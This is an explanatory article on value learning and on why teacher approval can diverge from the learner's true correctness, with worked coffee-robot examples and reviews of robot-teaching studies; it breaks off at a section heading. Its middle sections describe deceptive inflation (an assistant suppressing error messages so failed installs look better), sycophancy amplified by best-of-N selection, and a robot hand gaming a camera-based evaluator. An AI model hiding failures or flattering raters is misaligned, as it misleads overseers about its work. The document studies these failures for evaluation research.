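# Satisfaction and correctness in evaluations of value learning

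## How a machine learns values from a teacher and how the result is scored

Value learning means inferring what a person wants from their choices, ratings, demonstrations, corrections or words. Engineers use it when a goal is hard to write down as a rule. For example, most people can tell when a cup of coffee has been carried well, but few could list in advance everything that involves. The person who supplies the evidence is the teacher, and the robot, model or program that draws the inference is the learner. The learner usually produces a reward function, a rule that assigns each behaviour or outcome a number for how desirable it is.

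To judge whether the learning worked, many studies ask the teacher how well the robot did, how hard it was to teach, and whether they would use it again. Others check the learned reward against a standard that does not depend on the teacher's answers. Papers often report both kinds of score, and readers can easily mistake one for the other.

### The teaching loop

Suppose a woman wants a robot arm to carry coffee across her desk. She cares a great deal about avoiding spills, would like the coffee soon, and does not want the cup to pass over her laptop. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) opens with nearly this case. In its example, the teacher concentrates on keeping the cup upright and lets the arm pass the laptop at varying distances, and the robot later carries coffee uncomfortably close to the laptop.

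The robot describes every possible path by a few measured quantities, called features. Here there are three, each running from 0 to 1: how far the cup tilts, how long the trip takes, and how close the cup comes to the laptop. The reward of a path is a weighted sum of its features:

R(path) = w₁ × tilt + w₂ × time + w₃ × closeness to laptop

Merker and colleagues use this linear form, as do most of the robot studies they build on. Say the teacher's true weights on tilt, time and closeness are −5, −1 and −4 (all the numbers in the coffee example are illustrative). These weights make up the target reward, which the learner is meant to recover. A straight path over the laptop, with tilt 0.1, time 0.2 and closeness 0.9, earns −4.3. A detour with tilt 0.1, time 0.5 and closeness 0.1 earns −1.4, so she prefers the detour. She could not state these weights, so the robot has to work them out from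 what she does. It starts with −5, −1 and 0, so it gives the laptop no weight.

She can teach by demonstration, guiding the arm through the motion by hand. The learner then looks for weights that make her path a likely choice.

She can also let the robot move and push it when it goes wrong. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, worked out how a robot can learn from such a push while the task is still running. The robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push and treats the bent path as the one she would have liked. It then compares the features of the two paths and shifts its weights:

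new weights = old weights + α × (features of her path − features of the robot's path)

The constant α sets the step size. If the robot starts on the straight path and her push changes that path to the detour, the feature differences are 0 for tilt, +0.3 for time and −0.8 for closeness. With α = 1, the weights become −5, −0.7 and −0.8. The robot replans at once and takes the detour, which scores −0.93 under the new weights, against −1.36 for the straight path.

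The robot now picks the right path of the two, but the laptop weight is still far from −4. The weight on time has also moved, from −1 to −0.7, which she never meant to teach. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning. They address it with a version of the rule that changes only the weight of the feature the person most likely meant to correct.

A third way to teach is by pairwise choice. The robot shows two paths, A and B, and she picks one. People do not choose with perfect consistency, so the standard model makes the choice a matter of probability:

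P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

The chance of picking the path with the higher reward depends only on the difference in reward. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, about 73% when they differ by 1, and about 95% for the 2.9 points between the detour and the straight path. *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) uses this model to update a belief, which is a probability for each candidate set of weights, after every answer. For example, the robot might consider only two laptop weights, 0 and −4, and think them equally likely. She then picks the detour. That choice had a 95% chance if the weight was −4 and a 43% chance if it was 0, so the belief in −4 rises from 50% to 69%.

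The robot then asks another question or makes another trip, she responds, and the process repeats. Bıyık and colleagues have their robot choose questions that the person can answer easily but whose answers it cannot predict, and stop once it expects to learn too little from another question to justify asking it.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots, follows the same scheme. People read two answers to a prompt and pick the better one. A neural network called the reward model replaces the weights and features. It turns a whole answer into one number, and developers adjust it until the choice formula gives the recorded choices a high probability. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards answers with high predicted reward, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. New answers can go back to the raters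 for another round. Unlike in the coffee case, the teachers are typically a pool of raters rather than the one person the system will serve, and nobody can look up how much weight the reward model gives accuracy, as one can look up a laptop weight of zero.

### What the teacher reports

Teacher approval is the teacher's rating of the learner or its output, including liking, trust and satisfaction. Subjective success is a narrower measure of how well the teacher thinks the learner has learned. Losey and colleagues had people rate their agreement with "I successfully taught the robot how to do the task" on a seven-point scale. Bıyık and colleagues used "The robot did what I wanted", along with an item on whether people would use the system again. They hypothesized that one robot would be "more successful at the task", and added in brackets "as evaluated by the users". This defines success openly,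 but anyone who forgets the qualification could mistake the finding for one about the robot's actual performance.

Workload is the effort and strain that the teacher reports. Researchers often measure it with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed at NASA in the 1980s with pilots in mind. The NASA manual defines its six scales as follows.

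| Scale | What the person rates | Ends of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking, deciding, remembering, searching | Low to high |
| Physical demand | Pushing, pulling, turning, controlling | Low to high |
| Temporal demand | Time pressure from the pace of the task | Low to high |
| Effort | How hard they had to work, in mind and body, to perform as they did | Low to high |
| Performance | How successful they think they were, and how satisfied they are with that | Good to poor |
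| Frustration | Feeling discouraged, irritated and stressed, as against content and relaxed | Low to high |

Each rating becomes a number from 0 to 100. In the full procedure, the person also picks, from each of the 15 pairs of scales, the one that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times it was picked, from 0 to 5, and the total score is the weighted average of the ratings. Many researchers skip the pairs and take a plain average, called the Raw TLX. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, found 29 studies that compared the two versions. The raw version was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in others, so Hart concluded that either version seems acceptable.

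The Performance scale matters most for value learning, because it makes the teacher's own judgment of success a small part of the workload score. If our teacher comes to think that the lesson failed and moves her Performance rating from 10 to 70, her Raw TLX goes up by 10 points with no change in how hard she worked. In the weighted version, the total goes up by 20 if Performance won all five of its comparisons. A lower workload score may therefore mean that the teaching was easier or that the teacher believed it had gone well, and a reader needs the separate scales to tell which.

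The scale also runs the opposite way from what people expect, with "good" at the low end. NASA warns in its instructions that this order has confused some people. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, suspect that this confusion explains why Performance ratings varied widely in their survey, which only 20 people completed. Helton, Jackson and colleagues (2022), in *The National Aviation and Space Agency Task Load Index (NASA-TLX)*, replaced both the Performance and Frustration items, reasoning that the original six items may not all measure the same thing.

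None of this makes the TLX a bad measure of strain, which is what Hart designed it for. Hart reviewed 550 studies and wrote that workload ratings "may or may not covary" with measured performance. Hart argues that designers need information about both workload and performance because a person can do a hard task well but under great strain, or find a dull watch-keeping task exhausting.

### What can be measured without the teacher's verdict

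Correctness is how closely the learned reward, or the behaviour that follows from it, matches the target, measured without asking the teacher how well it went. The commonest measure is regret. In this technical sense regret is the reward lost, under the target reward, by acting on the learned one:

regret = R(best path) − R(path the robot took), both scored with the target weights

A robot that carries coffee over the laptop when it could have taken the detour has a regret of −1.4 − (−4.3) = 2.9. Regret here means this difference in score, not a feeling. The term "later regret" will refer to a person wishing afterward that they had taught or chosen differently.

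Researchers need to know the target weights to compute regret. Losey and colleagues could not observe their participants' private preferences, so they chose the weights themselves, showed each participant the path those weights favour, and told them to correct the robot until it followed that path. With a known target, researchers can also compare the learned weights with the true ones directly. In their simulations, Bıyık and colleagues used the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 when they point the same way. When the target is unknown, researchers can hold out some of the teacher's choices and count how many the learner predicts.

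These measures can disagree. After the single push described above, the robot's weights have a cosine similarity of about 0.87 with the true weights, yet its regret on that desk is zero if the straight path and the detour are the only options. Regret is the more useful measure for someone who just wants coffee on that desk, but zero regret there is little evidence of how the robot would do on other desks.

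### The missing laptop

Now suppose the teacher gives her lessons on a bare desk, with the laptop in another room, so closeness to the laptop is 0 on every path. The robot keeps its starting weights of −5, −1 and 0 and carries the cup upright and quickly along the straight path. The teacher gives it seven out of seven, and the next week the laptop is back.

| | Lessons, no laptop | Next week, laptop on the desk |
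|---|---|---|
| Path the robot takes | Straight | Straight |
| Target reward of that path | −0.7 | −4.3 |
| Best path and its reward | Straight, −0.7 | Detour, −1.4 |
| Regret | 0 | 2.9 |
| Choice the robot predicts | Straight, which she prefers | Straight, though she prefers the detour |
| Teacher's rating | 7 out of 7 | Nobody asked |

Her rating was honest and, for what she saw, accurate, because the robot did exactly what she wanted on every trip. More lessons on the bare desk would not have helped. Under the correction rule, the laptop weight changes only when two paths differ in closeness, and here they never do. With pairwise choices, the candidate weights of 0 and −4 both give the straight path a 57% chance of being chosen, so the belief stays at 50% after any number of answers. Merker and colleagues make the general point that when demonstrations never exercise a feature, every possible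 weight on it explains them equally well, so the learner cannot tell a teacher who does not care about the feature from one who had no occasion to show that she does.

The regret column also shows that a measurement can miss an error. Regret was zero on the bare desk too, and held-out decisions from the same lessons would have shown nothing wrong. The gap is visible only in a test with the laptop present or in a direct check of the weights (cosine 0.79). The advantage of the correctness measures is that a researcher can run them on situations the teacher never watched.

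Something close to this happened in a study by Bıyık and colleagues. Participants taught a robot arm to reach a goal while avoiding a block, and the researchers then moved the block. Several robots that had learned from demonstrations alone had put too much weight on avoiding the block, and when it was nearer than in training, they did not try to reach the goal. The participants rated the robots after watching these test runs, so their ratings could reflect the failure. They might well have missed it if they had rated the robots straight after training.

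A robot can also lack a laptop feature entirely, which is worse. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, showed that even learners that track their own uncertainty fail in this case, because they estimate which of their candidate rewards is right without allowing for the possibility that all of them may be wrong.

A teacher's approval, workload and subjective success might be used to support two kinds of claim about regret, error against a known target or agreement with held-out decisions. An absolute claim would be that a rating of six out of seven means regret is low. A comparative claim would be that the learner teachers rate higher has learned more accurately. The comparative claim is weaker and could hold where the absolute one fails. On the bare desk both fail, because a robot with a laptop weight of −4 would have moved exactly like the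 robot with a weight of 0, and the teacher would have had no reason to rate them differently.

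## Theory of when approval tracks correctness

There is a good argument that the teacher's rating cannot be wrong. If the robot's job is to learn what she wants, only she can say whether it has. An outside judge who marks the coffee robot down for spilling is only applying the judge's own dislike of spills. On this view, approval is correctness, and a researcher who insists that a happy teacher has a badly taught robot is judging it by someone else's values instead of hers.

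Formal work on value learning accepts that the teacher has sole authority over what the robot should learn. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) treats teaching as a game in which a human teacher and a robot share one payoff, but only the teacher knows the reward function behind it. The payoff is either the reward the robot goes on to collect or the accuracy of its estimate of the reward function, and it does not include the teacher's opinion of the robot. A researcher can therefore accept the teacher's authority over the target and still measure how close the robot came to it.

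The argument wrongly equates what she approves of now, after watching some behaviour, with what she would choose in other conditions. She approved of the straight path on the bare desk, but with the laptop there she would choose the detour. She may approve of a cup that drips on the side facing away from her. If she teaches in a hurry, she may love the fast robot but prefer the careful one on a calmer morning.

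In the laptop and drip cases, her rating combined a value with a belief about what the robot does or will do. She is the authority only on the value, so correcting the belief does not overrule it. The hurried morning is harder because both verdicts are hers and no fact settles which one counts. A researcher has to choose one as the target and state that choice, and a reader who would have chosen the other can fairly reject the resulting measure of correctness.

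*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) lists three reasons a person's feedback may not reflect their values. The person may not see all of the AI's behaviour. They may see it but be unable to judge it, as with a mathematical proof beyond their competence. Or they may not know their own values well enough to give what they see a numerical score.

Approval is evidence of correctness, and in favourable conditions it is excellent evidence. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates a result by Skalse and colleagues about a teacher who sees everything and whose choices follow the standard choice formula. With unlimited comparisons, her choices determine the total reward of every course of behaviour up to a constant, and therefore determine the best behaviour. Even a teacher who sees nothing would give correct feedback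 if she knew exactly how the robot behaves and reasoned perfectly, though Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic.

Satisfaction and low workload are also worth having for their own sake. People may well stop using a robot that learns perfectly but has to ask 200 tiring questions to do it. A study that finds one robot more pleasant to teach has found something useful, as long as it reports only that.

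### What else goes into a rating

A simple way to think about a rating is as a sum:

approval = correctness + fluency + effort + agreement + expectation + noise

Correctness is the rating the learner would get from a teacher who responded only to correctness. Fluency is the effect of the learner's smooth or confident manner. Effort is the effect of the work the teacher put in, which can lower the rating if a tiring lesson annoys her, or raise it if she values the learner more for having worked on it (effort justification). Agreement is the higher rating the learner gets for going along with her, which underlies sycophancy in chatbots. Expectation is the effect of what she believed about the learner beforehand, for example if someone had introduced it as the improved version. Noise is variation between ratings that has nothing to do with the learner.

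The sum is a simplification, since the terms can interact. The agreement term is also not constant. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of human preference data and found that the preference for agreement varied in size and even in sign, depending partly on whether the user's claim was valid.

Small terms can reverse a ranking. Suppose robot A has learned the coffee task better than robot B, but A hesitates, asks many questions and queries one of the teacher's corrections. The numbers are illustrative points on a seven-point scale.

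| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Fluency | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Effort | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Agreement | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Expectation | 0 | +0.2 |
| Average approval | 4.1 | 5.1 |

Each term is at most half a point, but together they turn a one-point lead in correctness into a one-point deficit in approval. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) gives the general rule as an inequality: a worse system can look best only if the errors in its favour outweigh the value it loses.

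If individual ratings vary randomly around these averages with a standard deviation of 1.2, and each teacher rates one robot, A still comes out ahead by luck 28% of the time with one teacher per robot. That falls to 3% with ten teachers per robot and to almost zero with a hundred. Collecting more ratings therefore makes the study more likely to rank the robots incorrectly.

Teachers' biases distort a comparison between two robots when those biases depend on the method under test. If all teachers are generous, both robots gain equally and the comparison is unharmed. If some teachers like fast talkers and others don't, random assignment spreads them over both robots and their tastes act as noise. But the methods researchers want to compare usually differ in ways that cause method-dependent bias, because one asks more questions, moves more smoothly or needs more correcting than the other.

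### Choosing a winner by approval

Suppose a laboratory has ten versions of the coffee robot and ships the one that teachers rate highest. How much correctness does it gain over shipping one at random? Put approval (A) and correctness (C) on scales with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across versions, and assume that the two are jointly normal with correlation r. Then

C = r × A + √(1 − r²) × Z

where Z is a standard normal variable independent of A. Picking the highest A does nothing to Z, which still averages 0 in the winner. The winner's expected correctness is therefore r times the expected highest value among n standard normal draws.

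| Versions compared | Expected highest of n draws | Gain in correctness at r = 0.3 | Gain at r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.76 |

At a correlation of r = 0.3, choosing the teachers' favourite of ten versions gains 0.46 standard deviations of correctness, while choosing the most correct version would gain 1.54. A laboratory that could measure correctness directly would do better with the best of two versions than with the teachers' favourite of ten, and better with the best of three than with their favourite of a hundred. When two learners are compared, the one with higher approval is the more correct with probability ½ + arcsin(r)/π, or about 60% at r = 0.3, which is better than chance but too weak to support a paper's conclusions.

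The correlation between approval and correctness depends on the mix of bias and noise. Suppose that across versions correctness has a variance of 1 and the combined bias terms have a variance of 1, that the noise in a single rating has a variance of 8, and that all three are uncorrelated. One rating per version gives r ≈ 0.32. Averaging a hundred ratings per version removes almost all the noise and raises r to 0.69. More ratings cannot raise it above 0.71, because averaging does not remove the bias. If the more careful versions are also the ones that hesitate and ask, bias is negatively correlated with correctness, and r can fall to zero or below, which would make choosing by approval useless or harmful.

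The normal assumption is probably at its weakest among extreme winners, which is where selection operates. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived an exact result that does without it. Draw N answers from a language model and keep the one that a reward model scores highest. The change in how common any trait is, compared with the model's ordinary answers, equals

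N × covariance of the trait with U^(N−1)

where U is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than the given one. As N grows, the power N − 1 puts nearly all the weight on the very top scores.

Suppose 20% of a model's answers agree with a user's mistake. A quarter of these are charming enough to fill the top 5% of scores, and the rest fill the bottom 15%. On average, the agreeing answers score badly. Choosing the higher-scoring of two answers reduces the share of chosen answers that agree from 20% to 12%, but choosing the highest-scoring of twenty raises it to 64%. A laboratory that tested only mild selection, such as the best of two, would wrongly conclude that its scores protected against sycophancy.

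Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because a rater who shares the mistake in the prompt will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it. They did not test this conjecture, which bears directly on teachers grading their own learners. Their experiments used public reward models, which gave agreement a higher average score than correction on roughly 30–40% of prompts containing a user's false belief.

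### When the teacher sees only part of what happened

A teacher without these biases can still prefer the worse learner if she can't see part of its behaviour. Lang and colleagues worked out what happens when a system trains on such a teacher's choices.

In this model, an AI system passes through a sequence of states with a true total reward, called the return, G. The teacher sees only observations, such as a log file. She forms a belief about which sequences could have produced them and averages the return over that belief. The result, G_obs, is the return as it looks to her. A learner that assumes she saw everything will recover G_obs from her choices instead of G. It then trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, to maximize the average of G_obs. J is a policy's true average return, and J_obs is its average return as it looks to her.

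She can err in two directions:

overestimation = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation = max(0, G − G_obs)

Lang and colleagues then define two failures, each relative to a reference policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher J_obs. It shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error and a lower J. In overjustification, the system informs the teacher more accurately but performs worse as a result. Their example is a doctoral student who uses a whole weekly meeting to explain last week's work in detail. The adviser learns more about that work, but they have no time left to discuss what to do next.

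They proved that if the best-looking policy is not truly optimal, and a truly optimal policy does not look best, then the best-looking policy must show at least one of these failures relative to the optimal one. The difference J_obs − J always equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. The best-looking policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the optimal one, so J_obs − J is larger for it. It must therefore have higher overestimation, lower underestimation, or both. Higher overestimation combined with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and lower underestimation combined with the lower J is overjustification.

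In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and may then try to install CUDA, a software toolkit that needs the driver. The CUDA installation succeeds half the time. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also run the installation with a command that discards error messages, and a hidden failure subtracts 1 point more than an open one. When the log shows only the driver, the teacher thinks it equally likely that the assistant stopped there (a total of 1) or hid a failure (a total of −5), so she values that log at −2.

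| What the assistant does | True average return | As it looks to the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stops after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Hiding errors looks best to the teacher because a hidden failure looks like −2 when it is really −5. She suspects a cover-up half the time, but with these rewards her suspicion would have to exceed 83% before honest logging looked better.

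A teacher's suspicion can also lead to a bad choice. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten, so that stopping after the driver is best. A teacher who is 90% sure that a short log hides a failure values the short log at −4.4. An assistant trained on her choices then overjustifies by attempting the installation with full logging, which has a true average of −2.5, when stopping would have earned 1 point. In this version, no level of suspicion makes stopping look best. Below 83% the assistant hides its errors, and above 83% it makes an attempt it should have skipped.

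OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes something like deceptive inflation in a simulated robot hand. The hand was supposed to grasp objects but instead placed itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The developers addressed this by adding visual cues to the scene. In the theorem, too, "deceptive" describes an effect on the teacher's beliefs, and the proof does not require the system to intend that effect.

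The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation, comparisons are unlimited, the teacher averages over her beliefs as described, and the learner ignores the limits of her view. Real people do not compute such averages. Lang and colleagues regard their model as optimistic and expect practical problems to be at least as bad. That seems reasonable, though it is a judgment that the proof does not cover. The theorem also applies to policies that maximise J_obs, so it does not show how far a lightly trained system will go wrong, and it gives no estimate of how often the best-looking policy and the best policy differ. But the comparative claim about ratings needs only one case where they differ, and a teacher with this log file would honestly rate the worse assistant higher.

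More feedback would not solve the problem, because the bias comes from the teacher's partial view. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, also titled *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang agreed with a commenter that the problem would remain even if the learner already knew exactly how the teacher values every observation.

An obvious repair is to tell the learner what the teacher could see and what she believed. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulated cases where the ordinary method had failed, and it produced the optimal policy in three. In the fourth, shown in the table above, the assistant went on hiding errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the learner can infer from the teacher's choices only the average value she places on those two outcomes. A reward function can therefore rate a hidden success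 absurdly high and still fit her choices perfectly. This is the same problem as the laptop weight on a bare desk, and knowing her beliefs exactly does not solve it.

The method also needs a full description of those beliefs, which nobody has. Lang and Forré replace beliefs about entire histories with beliefs about a few features, such as whether the code works. They show that the feedback determines the person's values if those beliefs vary enough across observations to cover every combination of features that can occur. They propose using large pretrained models to supply the features, but the work is theoretical. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) extends the setting to a person and an assistant who both act, each with their own partial observations.

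Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, study feedback that teachers give before the outcome has happened. They distinguish foresight value, the benefit a person expects given what they believe after talking to the assistant, from hindsight value, the expected benefit when the outcome comes from a model of the world that the conversation did not influence. A shopping assistant that falsely promises 8K resolution raises foresight value but not hindsight value. When they trained assistants on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the benefit to simulated shoppers fell. They propose showing raters a simulated outcome before asking for the rating. They argue that the simulator can help even if it is inaccurate, because the assistant cannot exploit errors that do not depend on what it says.

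### The partial view of a robot's teacher

A person teaching a robot arm by hand watches only a few runs of a skill that the robot will need in many situations. Her view is therefore partial, even when nothing is hidden from her and nothing is trained to exploit what she misses. Sena and Howard (2019) built a model around this limitation in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*.

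Their model separates what the robot can do from what the teacher thinks it can do. She forms her estimate from the runs she has watched and from her prior beliefs about robots, and she uses it to decide what to demonstrate next and when to stop. Sena and Howard score the result without asking her:

efficacy = situations in the task that the robot handles ÷ all situations in the task

efficiency = efficacy ÷ number of demonstrations

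A teacher who overestimates the robot's abilities stops teaching too early, when there are still situations the robot cannot handle. If she underestimates the effect of her demonstrations, she keeps giving new ones that are nearly the same as those she has already given.

Suppose the robot must clear plants from any of 100 positions in a tray and can manage 60 of them (the numbers are again illustrative). The teacher demonstrates ten positions, watches the robot repeat those ten without a mistake, and gives it full marks. If she had watched ten random positions, she would have seen about six successes, give or take one or two. Random selection would remove the bias from her sample, and more runs would reduce the remaining noise.

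Sena and Howard ran almost this experiment with 36 workers at a plant nursery. One group saw no runs while teaching, and their average efficiency was 12.8%. A second group saw the robot repeat the position they had just demonstrated (13.9%), a third chose the test positions themselves (15.3%), and a fourth saw runs at the four corners and the centre of the tray after every demonstration (23.5%). Repeats helped people notice slips such as demonstrating the wrong plant, but gave no information about the other positions. People who chose their own tests did not do much better. This casts doubt on any study that lets teachers test the robot freely and then asks them how well it has learned.

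However, efficiency is a ratio, and the corners-and-centre group also left the most positions unlearned, 827 in total against 499 for the group that saw nothing. Each run took about 25 seconds and sessions stopped at 15 minutes, so watching five runs after every demonstration left less time to teach. Sena and Howard also consider that these teachers may have stopped too soon. The study therefore shows that well-chosen tests led to more useful demonstrations, but not that they led to better-taught robots. It measured teaching rather than approval, so any lesson for ratings is an inference.

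In an earlier experiment, 30 people guided a small robot through a maze from anywhere in a starting zone. Without feedback, they tended to give too few demonstrations, and only seven did reasonably well. With a map showing which of 140 starting points the robot could already handle, all of them came close to full coverage. Median efficiency rose from 7.6% to 13.4%.

Both experiments depended on a list of the situations that count, 100 plants in one and 140 starting points in the other. Sena and Howard acknowledge as a limitation of their framework that it is difficult to identify the task the user really has in mind. Testing random positions would not have helped the coffee teacher either, unless someone had thought to include a laptop on the desk.

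## Robot-teaching studies that record both opinion and performance

Sena and Howard did not ask the nursery workers to rate their robots, so their experiments cannot show whether a better-taught robot gets a better rating. To find out, researchers have to record both the teacher's rating and the robot's performance from the same lessons. Few studies of people teaching robots do this, and most of those that do have thirty participants or fewer. These studies bear directly on the comparative claim that the learner with the higher rating from teachers has learned more accurately.

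### A faster learner that earned no better ratings

In *Interactive Robot Task Learning*, Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues (2022) had 30 people teach Pepper, a 1.2-metre humanoid robot, to play cup-and-ball. The robot held a cup with a ball hanging from it on a string and had to swing the ball up into the cup. Anyone watching could see whether it had succeeded, so judging success didn't depend on hidden behaviour or personal taste. The researchers expected people to teach better by comparing two movements than by rating one at a time. They also expected the people who compared movements to give better ratings for the robot's success, their own satisfaction, the robot's social qualities, the system's usability and their workload.

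Every lesson started from the same recorded arm movement, which missed the cup. Fifteen teachers watched one movement at a time and gave it one to five stars. After ten movements, the robot averaged them, giving more weight to those with more stars, and tried ten new variations of that average. The other fifteen teachers watched two movements and picked the better one. The robot made these two by adding a random change to its current movement and subtracting the same change from it, and it adopted the teacher's choice at once. A lesson ended after five hits in a row or 80 movements.

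| | Star ratings | Pairwise choices | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement on which the first hit came | 36 | 19 | below 0.01 |
| Share of movements that hit | 0.18 | 0.30 | below 0.05 |
| Lessons that never reached five hits in a row | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 | not reported |
| Length of lesson, in seconds | 389 | 432 | 0.58 |
| Rated success (1 to 5) | 4.18 | 3.73 | 0.14 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.62 | 3.57 | 0.54 |
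| Robot's competence (1 to 9) | 6.43 | 5.87 | 0.43 |
| Workload (1 to 5, lower is easier) | 1.91 | 2.06 | 0.70 |

The pairwise teachers trained a robot that hit sooner and more often, but they rated its success slightly lower. Ratings of satisfaction, competence and workload leaned the same way, though they come from the same 30 people and so are not independent evidence.

Hindemith and colleagues conclude that both groups "equally perceived the task as successful, satisfying, usable, and demanding". A non-significant difference between two groups of 15 cannot establish that. The 95% interval for the difference in rated success, calculated from the published means and standard deviations, runs from about 0.2 points in favour of pairwise teaching to about 1.1 points in favour of stars. If the true difference among teachers in general were half a point, a study of this size would find a significant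 difference little more than one time in three. For an 80% chance of finding one, the true difference would have to be almost 0.9 points on a five-point scale. The interval does make it unlikely that the robot that learned faster had a sizeable advantage in rated success, as the researchers had predicted it would.

The researchers explain the mismatch between ratings and performance by noting that nearly all the robots eventually learned the game (only one in each group never did). A teacher who has just watched several hits may reasonably call the robot very successful whether the first hit came on movement 19 or movement 36. Each teacher also saw only one robot, so they had nothing to compare it with. The ratings and hit counts may therefore have diverged partly because they measured different things. Even so, the questionnaire would not have helped someone who wanted to know which interface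 teaches faster.

The interviews suggest why the robot learned less from star ratings. Several teachers gave five stars for near misses early on but later only for hits. Two gave generous ratings to motivate the robot, though encouragement could not motivate it. None of the teachers who made pairwise comparisons reported changing strategy.

The pairwise robot might also have learned faster because its algorithm was better, regardless of who taught it. To check, the researchers replaced the human teachers with two webcams that measured how far the ball was from the centre of the cup as it fell past the rim. One algorithm used this distance instead of star ratings, and the other used it to pick the winner of each pair. Over 30 runs of each, the pairwise algorithm hit on 19% of movements and the star-rating algorithm on 25%, with the first hit coming at about the same point for both. Pairwise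 learning was therefore 6 percentage points behind with cameras, after being 12 points ahead with human teachers. By a rough calculation from the published figures, this 18-point difference is nearly three standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation for it.

Hindemith and colleagues credit the human teachers, with good evidence. The pairwise robots with human teachers even outperformed those with cameras, perhaps because people noticed things that the distance at the rim does not capture, such as the ball's momentum. The choice of interface changed how well people taught, but their ratings did not reflect the difference.

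### A robot that asks questions

Opinion and performance agreed better in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010), which compared a robot that only listens with one that asks for examples. Twenty-four people taught Simon, a humanoid robot with a head, arms and torso, to recognise pictures made of two paper shapes. The 24 cut-outs differed in colour, shape and size, and allowed 552 arrangements of one piece above another. A "house", for example, was a pink triangle of any size above a square of any size and colour.

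The teacher laid out two pieces and told Simon that they were or were not a house, or tested it by asking. Simon kept all the rules that best fitted the examples so far and answered by majority vote among them. Each person taught it in four modes:

- In the passive mode, Simon asked nothing.
- With constant questions, it requested a new example after every label, preferring one on which its surviving rules disagreed most.
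- With occasional questions, it made a request only if the last label had taught it nothing, or if more than 80% of the possible arrangements would teach it nothing.
- With questions on request, it waited for the teacher to ask whether it had any.

People taught the robot Simon until they were satisfied or thought it had stopped improving. The researchers compared the rule Simon had learned by the end with the true one and asked each teacher what percentage of future objects Simon would identify correctly.

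Only six of the 24 teachers taught the passive robot exactly the right rule. The robot learned significantly more accurately in all three questioning modes than in the passive mode, with no significant difference among the three. Teachers also found the questioning robot more intelligent, and they enjoyed the questions-on-request mode significantly more than the passive mode. A researcher choosing between a passive and a questioning robot on approval alone would therefore have chosen the more accurate learner.

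But the ratings seem to have responded to the questions themselves as well as to what Simon learned from them. Simon could ask for only one piece to be swapped at a time, so it sometimes requested an example it could already classify as a step towards a useful one. A few teachers caught this by testing it. Most took the questions as a sign of intelligence anyway, and one said they "made him seem smarter". Preferences also varied where accuracy did not. Asked to choose between occasional questions and questions on request, two-thirds took questions on request, often because they wanted control of the lesson. (With 24 people, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time.)

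The teachers overestimated the passive robot's accuracy and underestimated the questioning robot's, and the overestimate was larger. As in Sena and Howard's model, overestimating led people to stop too early, and underestimating led them to keep teaching after the robot had finished learning, so the questions saved no significant amount of time.

The study does not establish that questions make teachers more realistic, because the passive mode always came first, when people knew least about Simon and the task. Cakmak and colleagues varied the order of only the three questioning modes. They also paired each mode with one concept, so any difference between modes could reflect a difference between concepts, such as a house and an ice cream. Many teachers said they had judged the ease of a mode by how intuitive its concept was.

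The pattern of errors could even appear if the teachers had no idea how Simon was doing. Suppose every teacher guesses 85% regardless. If the passive robot is right 70% of the time and the questioning robot 98%, the guesses come out 15 points too high for one and 13 points too low for the other. (These numbers are illustrative.)

The choice of score can also make teachers look overconfident. Cakmak and colleagues measured accuracy with the F-score, which combines the share of the robot's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true examples that it finds. The teachers estimated a plain percentage of correct answers. The two measures can differ widely for a rare concept such as "house", which fits only 16 of the 552 arrangements. If Simon has learned everything except that the top piece must be a triangle, it calls 46 arrangements houses. It is right about 95% of all arrangements but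 has an F-score of 52%. A teacher who answered "95%" would be correct but would look badly overconfident compared with the F-score. This could inflate the overestimate for the passive robot, which usually ended with an imprecise rule, but would hardly affect a robot that had found the exact one.

### What teachers read into gestures and silence

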